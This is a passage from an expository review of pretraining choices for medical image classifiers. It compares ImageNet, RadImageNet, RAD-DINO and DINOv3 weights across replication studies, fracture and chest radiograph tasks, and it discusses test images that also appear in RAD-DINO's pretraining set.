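Juodelyte and colleagues take their results as a sign that transfer depends heavily on the network design and the training settings. They caution that the results do not show that ImageNet is the better dataset.

Their best evidence for this is a second experiment on thyroid ultrasound. Mei and colleagues had used 349 of the 480 available images, so the group trained ResNet50 on both the 349-image subset and the full set. They also compared their own training settings with those of Mei and colleagues, who used a learning rate ten times as high and only 30 passes through the images.

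| Thyroid images | Settings | ImageNet | RadImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349 | Original study | 81.7 | 85.4 |
| 349 | Juodelyte and colleagues | 87.6 | 85.9 |
| 480 | Original study | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| 480 | Juodelyte and colleagues | 64.9 | 62.7 |

RadImageNet leads with the original settings and ImageNet leads with the new ones, whichever set of images is used. On the 349 images, the new settings raised ImageNet's result by 5.9 points and RadImageNet's by only half a point, which suggests the original settings put ImageNet at a disadvantage. No single gap in the table is convincing, because the standard deviations range from 3.6 to 9.1 points.

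Adding the other 131 images lowered every AUROC by 19 to 23 points, several times the difference between any two sets of starting weights. A developer who compares a new thyroid classifier with a published score therefore needs to know which images the earlier group used.

The group recommend higher learning rates and longer training when fine-tuning from RadImageNet weights. This advice weakens their main comparison, which used one low learning rate for both sets of weights. If RadImageNet weights need a higher rate, the seven-task table understates their performance.

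### Ten runs with each of five networks

The replication by Kršul and colleagues, published in October 2026, covered more network designs and repeated each run ten times. It compared random weights and weights pretrained on ImageNet, RadImageNet and RadiologyNET, a dataset of 1.9 million images, more than half of them CT. The models were tested on the four-class chest CT dataset of 944 images, 6,000 brain MRI slices showing one of three tumour types or no tumour, and 4,083 radiographs of limbs, hips and shoulders with or without a fracture.

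The ten runs used different random seeds but the same training and test images, so they show how much a result depends on chance during training, but not how much it would change with other patients. All layers were trainable, and the learning rate was 0.0001 throughout.

ImageNet weights gave the best average in 12 of the 15 combinations of network and task, including all five networks on the fracture radiographs. RadiologyNET was best in the other three, all on chest CT. RadImageNet weights exist for only three of the five networks. The table shows their average F1 scores, in percent.

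| Task | Network | Random weights | ImageNet | RadiologyNET | RadImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | ResNet50 | 51.6 | 91.3 | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| Chest CT | InceptionV3 | 80.2 | 88.7 | 83.8 | 32.8 |
| Chest CT | DenseNet121 | 78.7 | 86.1 | 91.3 | 17.0 |
| Brain MRI | ResNet50 | 92.2 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 97.4 |
| Brain MRI | InceptionV3 | 93.4 | 99.2 | 97.3 | 95.6 |
| Brain MRI | DenseNet121 | 97.3 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 26.0 |
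| Fractures | ResNet50 | 90.7 | 93.4 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| Fractures | InceptionV3 | 90.4 | 93.5 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| Fractures | DenseNet121 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 92.3 | 87.3 |

ImageNet scored higher than RadImageNet in all nine rows, and every difference was statistically significant. Similarity between the pretraining images and the target images doesn't predict these results well. About half of RadImageNet's images are MRI, yet it was the weakest of the three pretrained starting points on brain MRI. Kršul and colleagues suggest that its MRI images cover too many parts of the body to help much with the brain.

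### What the fracture scores hide

The close F1 scores for fracture detection are misleading. The published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if "not fractured" is the positive class. About 82% of the radiographs have no fracture, so a program that called every image normal would get an F1 of 90.4%.

The same figures allow an estimate of how many fractures each ResNet50 found. In a set of 1,000 radiographs, about 824 would be normal and 176 would show a fracture. With ImageNet weights, recall for normal images was 94.6%, so the network would correctly call about 779 of them normal. Precision was 92.4%, so those 779 would be 92.4% of the roughly 843 images it called normal. The other 64 would be missed fractures.

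| ResNet50 starting weights | Fractures found, of 176 | False alarms, of 824 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 112 (64%) | 45 (5%) |
| RadImageNet | 82 (47%) | 37 (4%) |
| Random | 53 (30%) | 37 (5%) |

These counts are approximate because they come from averages over ten runs, but the 1.1-point gap in F1 corresponds to about 30 more fractures found and about 8 more false alarms per 1,000 radiographs. Part of this difference may come from where each network's scores fall relative to the decision threshold, and AUROCs would show how much. This is the clearest sign among these replications that the choice of starting weights could matter for radiographs.

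### The DenseNet121 failures

RadImageNet weights performed worst with DenseNet121. On brain MRI, the model failed in nine of ten runs, classifying most images of every kind as pituitary tumours. On chest CT, its F1 score was 17.0%, compared with 78.7% when training started from random weights.

Kršul and colleagues suspect the particular file of RadImageNet weights, or the way it responds to fine-tuning, because DenseNet121 worked normally from ImageNet and RadiologyNET weights. They doubt that the cause is the source images or a network that is too small. They also acknowledge that the group of settings used for all starting weights may not have suited the RadImageNet weights. The RadImageNet networks also had different final layers from the others, so the comparison did not vary the starting weights alone.

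Two other studies support this explanation. Frees, Bolling and Bhagirath (2025), in *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification*, found that InceptionV3 trained erratically from the RadImageNet weights for PyTorch. The separate weights for TensorFlow, the other main programming library, worked better. On knee ligament tears, the validation AUROC was 0.746 with the PyTorch weights and 0.833 with the TensorFlow weights. Kršul's group also used PyTorch, and their InceptionV3 was unstable on chest CT.

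DenseNet121 has performed well with the TensorFlow weights. In *RadImageNet and ImageNet as Datasets for Transfer Learning*, Okazaki, Mine and colleagues (2024) used these weights on two sets of dental radiographs, with lower learning rates and only the top ten layers unfrozen. DenseNet121 reached AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.95, the best of the four RadImageNet networks on both tasks. The failures are therefore weak evidence against pretraining on radiology images, though they are a good reason to test downloaded weights before relying on them.

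ResNet50 gives the fairest comparison because it trained normally from every set of pretrained weights. With that network, ImageNet weights beat RadImageNet weights by 5.0 points of F1 on chest CT, 1.5 on brain MRI and 1.1 on fractures.

### Where RadImageNet still does better

The dental results don't consistently favour ImageNet. Okazaki and colleagues tested networks on finding extra teeth in 200 panoramic radiographs of children and on telling a patient's sex from 400 side views of the skull. When they averaged over many settings, as the original study had done, ImageNet was 6.5 points ahead on the teeth, and RadImageNet was 0.7 points ahead on the skulls, a lead within the margin of error. After they tuned each network, ImageNet was level or ahead with all four designs on the teeth, but RadImageNet was ahead with three of the four on the skulls. They also cite a study by Zhang and colleagues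 in which a RadImageNet ResNet50 was consistently better at classifying spinal fractures on radiographs.

Some of the disagreement may come from how much of the network each study trained. *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss for Brain MRI Contrast Dose* (2026) compared frozen encoders on the four small tasks from the original RadImageNet comparison (ligament tears, meniscal tears, breast lesions and thyroid nodules). When only a new last layer was trained, the RadImageNet ResNet50 had a higher F1 score than the ImageNet ResNet50 on all four.

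In 88 short runs on ligament tears with a frozen encoder, Frees and colleagues found that RadImageNet weights tended to do better than ImageNet weights. They then trained the best configurations for 30 epochs with part of the encoder unfrozen. RadImageNet's results stopped improving while ImageNet's continued to rise, and ImageNet finished with an AUROC of 0.997 to RadImageNet's 0.959. On breast lesions, the short runs showed no clear difference, but ImageNet finished ahead in the longer runs, 0.964 to 0.889.

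A plausible explanation is that RadImageNet's features are initially closer to what these tasks need, but ImageNet's adapt better once the encoder can change. The evidence that ImageNet's features adapt better is weak. The final test sets had only 103 and 78 images, and the interval for the breast difference runs from almost zero to 15 points. Frees and colleagues acknowledge that their result may depend on the designs and settings they searched. In their short runs, the form of the final layers also made a bigger difference than the source dataset did.

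### What a network keeps from photographs

If pretraining on photographs transfers this well to scans, its benefit can't be specific to the objects in the photographs. In 2019, Raghu and colleagues looked for the source of that benefit by copying only some of the pretrained weights into a network and initializing the rest randomly.

They found that features were reused mostly in the lowest layers. Copying only the first layer of ResNet50 gave the largest increase in training speed, and each further block added less. The first layer of an ImageNet network contains many Gabor filters, striped patterns that respond to edges of a particular width and direction. Generating such filters from a mathematical formula and putting them in the first layer sped up training as much as copying the layer did, so that speedup does not seem to require pretraining on photographs or scans.

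Part of the benefit didn't involve features at all. For each layer, the group calculated the mean and variance of the pretrained weights and drew new random weights from a normal distribution with the same two values:

w ~ N(mean of the layer's pretrained weights, variance of the layer's pretrained weights)

This destroys every pattern the network had learned but preserves the typical size of the weights, which affects how strongly signals pass from one layer to the next. These are the AUROCs, in points, for ResNet50 on photographs of the retina.

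| Training images | Ordinary random weights | Random weights, rescaled | Full ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

With 10,000 images, rescaling the weights alone recovered 1.1 of the 1.5 points that ImageNet pretraining added. Any successful pretraining should produce sensibly sized weights, so neither source dataset has an obvious advantage for this part of the benefit.

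The result may not extend to a hospital with 2,000 images. When Raghu and colleagues cut the training set to 5,000 images, copying only the first pretrained layer added 0.7 points, while copying every layer added 2.4. So with little data, most of the benefit came from something beyond the first layer's edge detectors. The experiments also didn't test pretraining on medical images, so they help explain why photographs can work, but not why ImageNet would be better than RadImageNet.

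### Comparing the layers of two networks

Juodelyte and colleagues examined the second question by comparing the internal representations of networks pretrained on ImageNet and RadImageNet. Matching individual units doesn't work, because two layers can store the same information differently. For example, one layer might have two units with outputs u and v, while another has units with outputs u + v and u − v.

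Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, gets around this by comparing weighted mixtures of units. The researchers pass the same images through both networks and record the outputs of a given layer in two tables, X and Y. Each row is one position in one image, and each column is one channel, meaning the output of one filter. The method then looks for a mixture of X's columns and a mixture of Y's columns that rise and fall together as closely as possible:

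(a₁, b₁) = the weights that maximise corr(Xa₁, Yb₁)

It then finds a second pair of mixtures in the same way, with the condition that each is uncorrelated with the earlier mixture from its own network, and continues until there are p pairs. The similarity of the two layers is the average correlation:

ρ = (1/p) × [corr(Xa₁, Yb₁) + … + corr(Xaₚ, Ybₚ)]

A value of 1 means each layer can be rebuilt by mixing the other's channels, as with u and v above. The article's formula leaves out the division by p, but the text describes an average. The group used 64 channels and about 20,000 rows at a time, and averaged over five samples.

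Fine-tuning on the same target images made the ImageNet and RadImageNet networks less alike, contrary to the researchers' expectation. On knee MRI, the two networks' layers were already dissimilar before fine-tuning and became more so afterwards, and the other datasets showed similar patterns. Even the early layers, which should contain general edge detectors, were about as dissimilar as layers with random weights. RadImageNet's first-layer filters are visibly blurrier than ImageNet's, perhaps because scans have fewer sharp, regular edges than photographs.

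One possible explanation is that one or both networks memorised training images. Earlier work found that networks trained on random labels, which they can only memorise, end up less alike than networks that learn a real pattern. The group did not test this explanation directly.

They also checked whether networks that kept more of their pretrained features gained more from pretraining, and found no such relationship in any layer. This fits the idea that feature reuse is only part of the benefit, but the evidence is weak because there were only seven datasets, and the possible gain on each was limited by how well networks trained from random weights already did. On the chest radiographs, for example, no method could gain more than 2.1 points.

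### Different layers, similar mistakes

Networks that differ internally can still make the same predictions. Juodelyte and colleagues measured this with prediction similarity, the share of test images that two networks either both classify correctly or both misclassify.

Two accurate networks will often agree in this sense by chance. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected similarity is:

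a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Suppose the hospital trains one classifier with an accuracy of 0.90 and another with 0.85. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 of the images and both wrong on 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, for a similarity of 0.78. In a test set of 1,000 images, they would share 15 mistakes, and exactly one of them would be wrong on 220 images. If the better classifier's 100 mistakes were all among the other's 150, the similarity would be 0.95, the highest possible with these accuracies. The measured similarity has to be judged against 0.78 and 0.95, rather than 0 and 1.

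On average across the seven datasets, the fine-tuned ImageNet and RadImageNet networks agreed more than this chance level. They also agreed more than they had before fine-tuning. Some images are probably hard for any network because the sign of disease is faint or the label is wrong, and that alone would produce shared mistakes. The group also raises the possibility that both networks learned the same misleading cues.

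If the two classifiers tend to fail on the same patients, averaging their scores will correct fewer mistakes than a team might expect from models with different training.

### Does variety explain ImageNet's results?

The remaining argument for ImageNet is that its images are more varied. *ProtoCAM* (2026) uses this to explain the result of a small breast ultrasound study, in which ImageNet weights reached an F1 score of 90.96% and RadImageNet weights 90.79%. The paper calls the margin noticeable, but 0.17 percentage points is too small to need explaining. It also attributes the result to RadImageNet's sharp boundaries between bone and soft tissue, although nearly 29% of RadImageNet's images are ultrasound.

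Juodelyte, Ferrante and colleagues (2024) ran a better test in *On dataset transferability in medical image classification*. They fine-tuned a smaller network, ResNet18, on 11 medical tasks with 100 training images per class, and tuned the settings separately for each source dataset. ImageNet scored higher than RadImageNet on nine tasks. On pneumonia radiographs the two were almost level again, at 98.35 and 98.24 points. One of RadImageNet's two wins was large, at 96.93 to 92.58 on cross-sectional scans of the retina, which neither source dataset contains.

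The same study also tested a third pretraining source, a mixture of small medical datasets that included microscope images, skin photographs, retinal scans, CT and radiographs, with the target dataset left out each time. The mixture was less than half the size of RadImageNet but gave better results on 7 of the 11 tasks. This supports the argument for variety and shows that the variety needn't come from natural images. The mixture also benefited from covering types of image that RadImageNet lacks, so the result doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of similarity to the target.

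On the pneumonia radiographs, the mixture scored 98.45, slightly above ImageNet. A network pretrained only on chest radiographs scored 93.25, even though its source labels included pneumonia. The pneumonia figures here and in the 2021 and 2023 studies all come from one collection of young children's radiographs, so the three studies count as one test of the hospital's task.

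## The case for matching the image type: pretraining on radiographs

RadImageNet contains no radiographs, so comparing it with ImageNet can't show whether a chest classifier gains from pretraining on radiographs. Comparing pretraining on radiographs with pretraining on photographs would be more useful to the hospital in the example.

In one such comparison, which tested ResNet18 on pneumonia in children, pretraining on photographs worked better, but ResNet18 is a small network and was pretrained with labels. RAD-DINO, an encoder from Microsoft Research, is larger, was pretrained without labels and has performed much better.

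In *Exploring Scalable Medical Image Encoders Beyond Text Supervision*, Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) built RAD-DINO by taking a DINOv2 network pretrained on natural images and continuing its pretraining on about 838,000 chest radiographs. They left out the radiologists' reports, which several earlier encoders had learned from, because reports omit much of what an image shows. For example, MIMIC-CXR reports often describe a healthy chest as "No cardiopulmonary process", and training a network only to match that phrase does little to make it represent how one healthy chest differs from another.

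### How RAD-DINO learns

The radiographs came from six collections: ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, PadChest, the Brazilian hospital dataset BRAX, and 90,000 private images from American outpatient clinics. The group published the weights of a second version trained only on public images, so other papers often give RAD-DINO's training set as about 880,000 images.

RAD-DINO is a vision transformer with 87 million weights. It divides a 518 × 518 pixel image into 1,369 patches (37 × 37), each 14 pixels wide. It produces 768 numbers for each patch and another 768 for the whole image.

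Like RadioDINO, it learns through a student and a teacher copy of the network. Each step works as follows:

1. A program cuts several crops from one radiograph. Some cover most of the chest, and others cover a small part of it.
2. The teacher processes the large crops, while the student processes crops of both sizes.
3. The student adjusts its whole-image output for each crop to match the teacher's output for a large crop of the same radiograph.
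4. The program also hides random patches from the student, which has to predict the teacher's output for them. The teacher receives the image with nothing hidden.
5. The student's weights move in the direction that reduces both errors. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's.

To measure the match in step 3, each network turns its output into a list of probabilities that add up to 1. The categories have no names and acquire a meaning only through training. If tₖ is the teacher's probability for category k and sₖ is the student's, the error is:

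error = −Σₖ tₖ log sₖ

Suppose there are only two categories and the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2. A student that answers 0.5 for each has an error of 0.69. If it answers 0.8 and 0.2, the error falls to 0.50, the lowest possible for that teacher output.

The teacher learns nothing directly from the images. After each step, its weights become a running average of the student's:

teacher ← m × teacher + (1 − m) × student

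Here m is slightly below 1, so the teacher changes slowly and gives the student a stable target.

The two networks could match each other perfectly by giving the same output for every radiograph. DINOv2 prevents this by processing the two outputs differently and adding a term to the error that pushes the features of different images apart.

Matching crops mostly teaches the network about overall shape, while predicting hidden patches teaches it about local texture. When Pérez-García and colleagues removed hidden-patch prediction, a simple layer trained on the frozen features traced chest tubes and pneumothorax (air in the space around the lung) less accurately. The Dice score fell from 63.0% to 41.3% for chest tubes and from 53.4% to 35.8% for pneumothorax.

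The group changed DINOv2's method slightly for radiographs. They used larger crops and blurred the teacher's images less, because a finding can depend on fine texture and on its surroundings. Pretraining ran for 60,000 steps of 640 images each, or about 46 passes through the collection.

### Photographs first, then radiographs

Pérez-García and colleagues also tested how much of RAD-DINO's performance came from its initial training on photographs. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on 1,500 images from VinDr-CXR, a set of Vietnamese chest radiographs labelled by radiologists. The hospital has close to that number of images.

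Their measure was AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against sensitivity. Precision is the share of flagged images that have the finding. Random scores give an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of all images with the finding, so a value of 30 can be good for a rare finding and poor for a common one.

| Starting weights | Further pretraining on radiographs | Mean of seven findings | Tuberculosis | Enlarged heart |
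|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | No | 31.6 | 29.9 | 51.0 |
| Random | Yes | 45.9 | 46.7 | 73.7 |
| DINOv2 | Yes | 52.8 | 66.3 | 69.9 |

Pretraining on radiographs alone beat pretraining on photographs alone by 14.3 points, although DINOv2's collection of 142 million images is about 170 times as large. A much bigger DINOv2 model with 1.1 billion weights reached only 33.5. These results are strong evidence for matching the image type, at least when the encoder stays frozen and can't adapt to radiographs.

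Starting from photographs added another 6.9 points on average, with gains of almost 20 points on tuberculosis and on pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lung). Pérez-García and colleagues note that both are uncommon in intensive care datasets, so the general features learned from photographs may have helped most where there were few radiograph examples. For an enlarged heart, the network that started from random weights did slightly better. Longer pretraining might narrow the average gap, since a network that starts from random weights has more to learn.

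RAD-DINO combines the two sources, so the hospital doesn't have to choose between them. Other groups also combine them. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) started from DINOv3 weights and pretrained 22 encoders on MIMIC-CXR radiographs to study differences between patient groups.

### RAD-DINO against other encoders

Pérez-García and colleagues compared RAD-DINO with encoders trained to connect images with text. The table also includes DINOv2 for reference. All the encoders were frozen. The pneumonia images come from a challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

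| Encoder | Pretraining data | Seven findings, VinDr-CXR (AUPRC) | Pneumonia, RSNA (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 336 pixels | 400 million web images with text | 23.4 | 84.2 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million natural images | 31.6 | – |
| BioViL-T | 197,000 radiographs with reports | 32.4 | 86.9 |
| BiomedCLIP | 15 million figures with captions from medical articles | 35.9 | 87.5 |
| CheXzero | 377,000 radiographs with reports | 40.0 | 87.9 |
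| MRM | 377,000 radiographs with reports | 51.3 | 89.0 |
| RAD-DINO | DINOv2 weights, then 838,000 radiographs | 52.8 | 88.4 |

The encoders pretrained on radiographs mostly scored higher on VinDr-CXR than the general ones. BiomedCLIP was trained on 15 million medical figures, but only about 222,000 of them contained X-rays, and it scored 17 points lower than RAD-DINO. BioViL-T is an exception, since it was trained entirely on radiographs and their reports but scored lower than BiomedCLIP and barely higher than DINOv2.

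The differences on pneumonia are much smaller. RAD-DINO's AUROC was 4.2 points above CLIP's and 0.6 points below that of MRM, which learns by filling in hidden parts of both images and reports. The group suggests that public datasets contain so many cloudy patches and pneumonia-related images that every medical encoder learns to recognise them. The benefit to the hospital is therefore likely to be smaller than the VinDr-CXR average suggests.

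On VinDr-CXR, RAD-DINO beat MRM most clearly on pulmonary fibrosis (59.4 against 47.1) and tuberculosis (66.3 against 59.3). Each appears in fewer than 1% of the reports in MIMIC-CXR, MRM's only source of images, whereas RAD-DINO's collection also covers outpatients in several countries. When the group pretrained RAD-DINO on about as many images as MRM used, the two did about equally well. Adding PadChest improved RAD-DINO's results, which the group attributes to the wider range of findings among outpatients. So variety seems to matter in pretraining on radiographs, as it does with photographs.

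Image size explains only part of the advantage. RAD-DINO takes 518-pixel images, which are larger than those of every other encoder in the table except DINOv2. A version pretrained at 224 pixels lost accuracy on pneumothorax and chest tubes but still beat the encoders that learn by matching images to text. RAD-DINO learned only from chest radiographs, so these results may not apply to radiographs of bones or teeth.

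### Adding 3.5 million radiographs

If 838,000 radiographs helped this much, several million more might help further. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this by continuing RAD-DINO's pretraining on 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, 1 million and 3.5 million chest radiographs from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group.

They did the same with MedImageInsight, a medical encoder about four times as large that learns by matching images to text. It was originally pretrained on about 500,000 chest radiographs and 3.3 million other medical images. They gave the two encoders equal computing time at each size, then froze them and trained classifiers on top. The table shows mean AUPRC.

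| Encoder | Mayo Clinic, before | Mayo Clinic, after 3.5 million | VinDr-CXR, before | VinDr-CXR, after 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 49.6 | 50.4 | 60.2 | 57.7 |
| MedImageInsight | 50.3 | 52.8 | 52.0 | 58.9 |

RAD-DINO gained less than a point on the Mayo Clinic's own images. Ilse and colleagues describe the gains with a power law:

score = α × (number of radiographs)ᵏ

For RAD-DINO, k was 0.004, so ten times as many radiographs would multiply the score by 10^0.004, or about 1.009. That would raise a score of 50 by about half a point. For MedImageInsight, k was 0.012, and the same increase in radiographs would raise a score of 50 by about 1.4 points. The group concludes that raising average performance much further may take billions of images, and recommends collecting examples of the findings that encoders handle worst.

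RAD-DINO got worse on VinDr-CXR after the extra pretraining. Ilse and colleagues suspect that this pretraining fitted the model to one institution's images and made it lose some of what it had learned from its more varied original collection. The size of the drop is uncertain because the VinDr-CXR test set had only about 900 images. RAD-DINO's scores here are higher than in the earlier test because this group used a different classifier and split the images differently.

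Some gains were also larger than the average. RAD-DINO's AUPRC for rib fractures at the Mayo Clinic rose from 42.8 to 46.1. It also became much better at tracing tubes on another public dataset. For feeding tubes, a measure of the distance between the traced and true outlines fell from 38.9 to 24.8.

This suggests that a hospital with 2,000 labelled radiographs and many more unlabelled ones could pretrain RAD-DINO on its own images, since RAD-DINO can learn without labels. In this study, it took 100,000 local images to beat the published RAD-DINO significantly on findings from the same institution. Pretraining on that many took a little over an hour on 32 high-end graphics processors. The gain was small, though, and a hospital that starts from the published weights gets most of the benefit without this step.

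### From adults to children

A classifier may also have to read radiographs from patients unlike those it was trained on. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) trained eight networks on 11,894 adult radiographs from VinDr-CXR to recognise pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumours, other diseases and the absence of any finding. They tested the networks on adults and on 1,397 radiographs of children from a separate Vietnamese dataset, PediCXR.

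The group adapted each network in three ways: training only a new last layer, training that layer and the encoder's last block, and training the whole network. These are the mean AUROCs over three runs for six of the networks.

| Encoder | Children, last layer only | Children, last block too | Children, all layers | Adults, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 79.2 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 93.2 |
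| MedCLIP | 79.3 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 92.4 |
| BiomedCLIP | 75.0 | 74.3 | 71.8 | 86.0 |
| DINOv2 | 57.2 | 73.4 | 71.1 | 84.7 |
| DenseNet121, ImageNet | 56.1 | 63.1 | 66.4 | 88.4 |
| BioViL-T | 39.2 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 87.9 |

RAD-DINO was the most stable. Its AUROC on children stayed near 79 no matter how much of the network the group trained, and it had the best result in both settings where the group updated the encoder. It still scored 13 to 14 points lower on children than on adults.

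The comparison between RAD-DINO and DINOv2 is the most informative because the two networks have the same design and size. RAD-DINO's lead on children fell from 22 points with a frozen encoder to about 8 points after full fine-tuning.

The 8-point lead probably overstates RAD-DINO's advantage. DINOv2 did worse with all layers trained than with only the last block trained, even on adults, where its AUROC fell from 87.3 to 84.7. That suggests the settings for full fine-tuning didn't suit it. If each encoder is judged by its best result, RAD-DINO leads by about 6 points on both adults and children.

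BioViL-T again shows that matching the image type isn't always enough. With a frozen encoder, its AUROC on children was 39.2, which means it ranked more pairs of images wrongly than correctly. Inácio and colleagues suggest its ResNet50 design and its pretraining method as possible reasons, but their experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

Age isn't the only difference between the two datasets either. Three radiologists labelled each adult training image and one labelled each child's, and the images may have come from different equipment. Some findings were rare among the children, so their AUROCs are unreliable, yet they count as much as the others in the average. RAD-DINO coped better than most when the dataset and patients changed together, but the results don't show how much of the drop was due to age.

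### Larger collections of photographs

Radiograph collections are far smaller than photograph collections. DINOv3 was trained on about 1.7 billion natural images, about 2,000 times the number of radiographs used to train RAD-DINO. An encoder trained on that many photographs might learn features so general that pretraining on radiographs adds little.

Earlier results gave this argument some support. In a 2024 study of more than 800,000 chest radiographs, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that DINOv2 could match or surpass supervised ImageNet pretraining. In a later study of DINOv3, they used 816,183 radiographs from seven hospital datasets, six of adults and one of children, and fine-tuned every layer. The averages below, which cover the six adult datasets, are calculated from the published AUROCs.

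| Network | Starting weights | Adults, 224 pixels | Adults, 512 pixels | Children, 224 pixels | Children, 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | ImageNet, with labels | 83.6 | 83.9 | 73.2 | 73.7 |
| Vision transformer | DINOv2 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| Vision transformer | DINOv3 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 72.7 | 73.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | ImageNet, with labels | 83.8 | 85.3 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
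| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | DINOv3 | 84.4 | 86.0 | 73.8 | 73.6 |

At 224 pixels, DINOv3 had no average advantage over DINOv2, although it was pretrained on many more images. It did better only at 512 pixels, which is consistent with its added training stage for high-resolution images. For ConvNeXt-B with ImageNet weights, moving from 224 to 512 pixels added 1.5 points, and then switching to DINOv3 weights added another 0.7. A hospital that already uses ImageNet weights may therefore gain more from using larger images than from switching to weights pretrained on a better set of photographs, although each pass through the larger training images takes about three times as long.

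The advantage also held at other hospitals. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained networks on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. With ConvNeXt-B at 512 pixels, DINOv3 weights scored 78.3 on ChestX-ray14 and 80.7 on CheXpert, compared with 77.0 and 79.8 for ImageNet weights.

None of the choices made a significant difference on children. This is consistent with the results of Inácio and colleagues, who trained only on adults and compared a much wider range of encoders. In this study, the networks trained on 7,728 radiographs of children, and all the starting weights came from natural images. An encoder's source may matter less once the training images come from the patient group being tested, but this study can't confirm that because it didn't include a radiograph encoder.

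DINOv3's lead also depended on the quality of the labels. The group randomly flipped a growing share of the VinDr-CXR training labels. With correct labels, a transformer with DINOv3 weights scored 90.3 and one with ImageNet weights scored 86.4. With 40% of labels flipped, DINOv3 fell to 77.9 and ImageNet to 80.7. The results between these points were erratic. At 20%, DINOv3 led by 7.3 points, which puts ImageNet at about 77.3, below its score at 40%. Random variation between training runs probably explains some of this, so the reversal at 40% is weak evidence that ImageNet weights tolerate bad labels better.

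Even with 7 billion weights, the photograph encoder DINOv3 still needed fine-tuning. When frozen, it scored about 3 to 5 points below the best fine-tuned network at 512 pixels. Low-rank adaptation, which needs less computation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of additional ones. It scored 1.3 to 5.1 points below full fine-tuning. RAD-DINO lost much less when frozen. In the experiment by Inácio and colleagues, its AUROC on adults was 92.3 when only a new last layer was trained and 93.2 when everything was trained. A hospital that can't fine-tune a whole network therefore has more reason to start with an encoder pretrained on radiographs.

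### DINOv3 against BiomedCLIP

The study of seven datasets included no medical encoder. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared frozen DINOv3 encoders of three sizes with BiomedCLIP on two chest radiograph datasets, using 256-pixel images. These are the AUROCs in points.

| Encoder | ChestX-ray14, 14 findings | RSNA pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 77.7 | 88.3 |
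| DINOv3, small | 77.9 | 86.7 |
| DINOv3, base | 78.3 | 86.7 |
| DINOv3, large | 78.7 | 87.1 |

DINOv3 scored up to a point higher than BiomedCLIP on ChestX-ray14, but BiomedCLIP scored 1.2 points higher on pneumonia, the hospital's own task. It's impressive that DINOv3 came this close without medical pretraining. But BiomedCLIP represents medical pretraining poorly here, because so few of its images are X-rays. In the tests by Pérez-García and colleagues, it scored lower than RAD-DINO on every benchmark.

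DINOv3 did much worse on images that look less like photographs. Liu and colleagues tested it on pathology slides, which show stained tissue under a microscope. For detecting cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, the small DINOv3 had an AUROC of 84.0 and the base version 80.5. A ResNet50 with ImageNet weights reached 84.2, and UNI, an encoder pretrained on pathology slides, reached 96.5. DINOv3 also did poorly at outlining tumours on PET scans, probably because its features follow the shape of organs rather than the tracer. Matching the image type may help more for these images than for chest radiographs, where even pretraining on photographs works fairly well.

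Neither of these studies tested DINOv3 against RAD-DINO, but their results against DINOv2 on VinDr-CXR allow a rough comparison. With fine-tuned transformers at 224 pixels, DINOv3 scored 1.0 point higher than DINOv2 in the tests by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues. RAD-DINO scored about 6 points higher than DINOv2 in the tests by Inácio and colleagues. The two groups used different labels and training settings, so the difference between these leads is only approximate, but it favours pretraining on radiographs.

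### Test images inside the pretraining set

Comparisons with RAD-DINO are flawed because its developers pretrained it on most of the large public chest radiograph collections, which other researchers also use for testing. Lotfinia and colleagues checked the published list of RAD-DINO's pretraining images against their test set, matching images by file name or, for CheXpert, by patient, study and view. The list contained 114,625 of their 125,992 test radiographs, or 91%.

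| Dataset | Test radiographs | In RAD-DINO's pretraining list |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 44,636 | 40,828 |
| CheXpert | 29,318 | 29,318 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 25,596 | 25,596 |
| PadChest | 22,045 | 18,883 |
| VinDr-CXR | 3,000 | 0 |
| VinDr-PCXR (children) | 1,397 | 0 |

Because RAD-DINO was pretrained on these images, its features may represent them better than they represent a new patient's radiograph. That could raise its scores without making it more useful in practice, even though it learned without labels and so couldn't have memorised the diagnoses. Lotfinia and colleagues identified a similar problem with a DenseNet121 from the TorchXRayVision library, which was pretrained on the same four collections with their labels. They repeated some of their statistical analysis without these two encoders.

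The overlap probably also affects the pneumonia result in the original RAD-DINO study. The RSNA challenge took its radiographs from ChestX-ray14, and RAD-DINO's pretraining set included all 112,120 of that dataset's images. RAD-DINO still didn't beat MRM on this task, and its true advantage on pneumonia may be smaller than the table shows.

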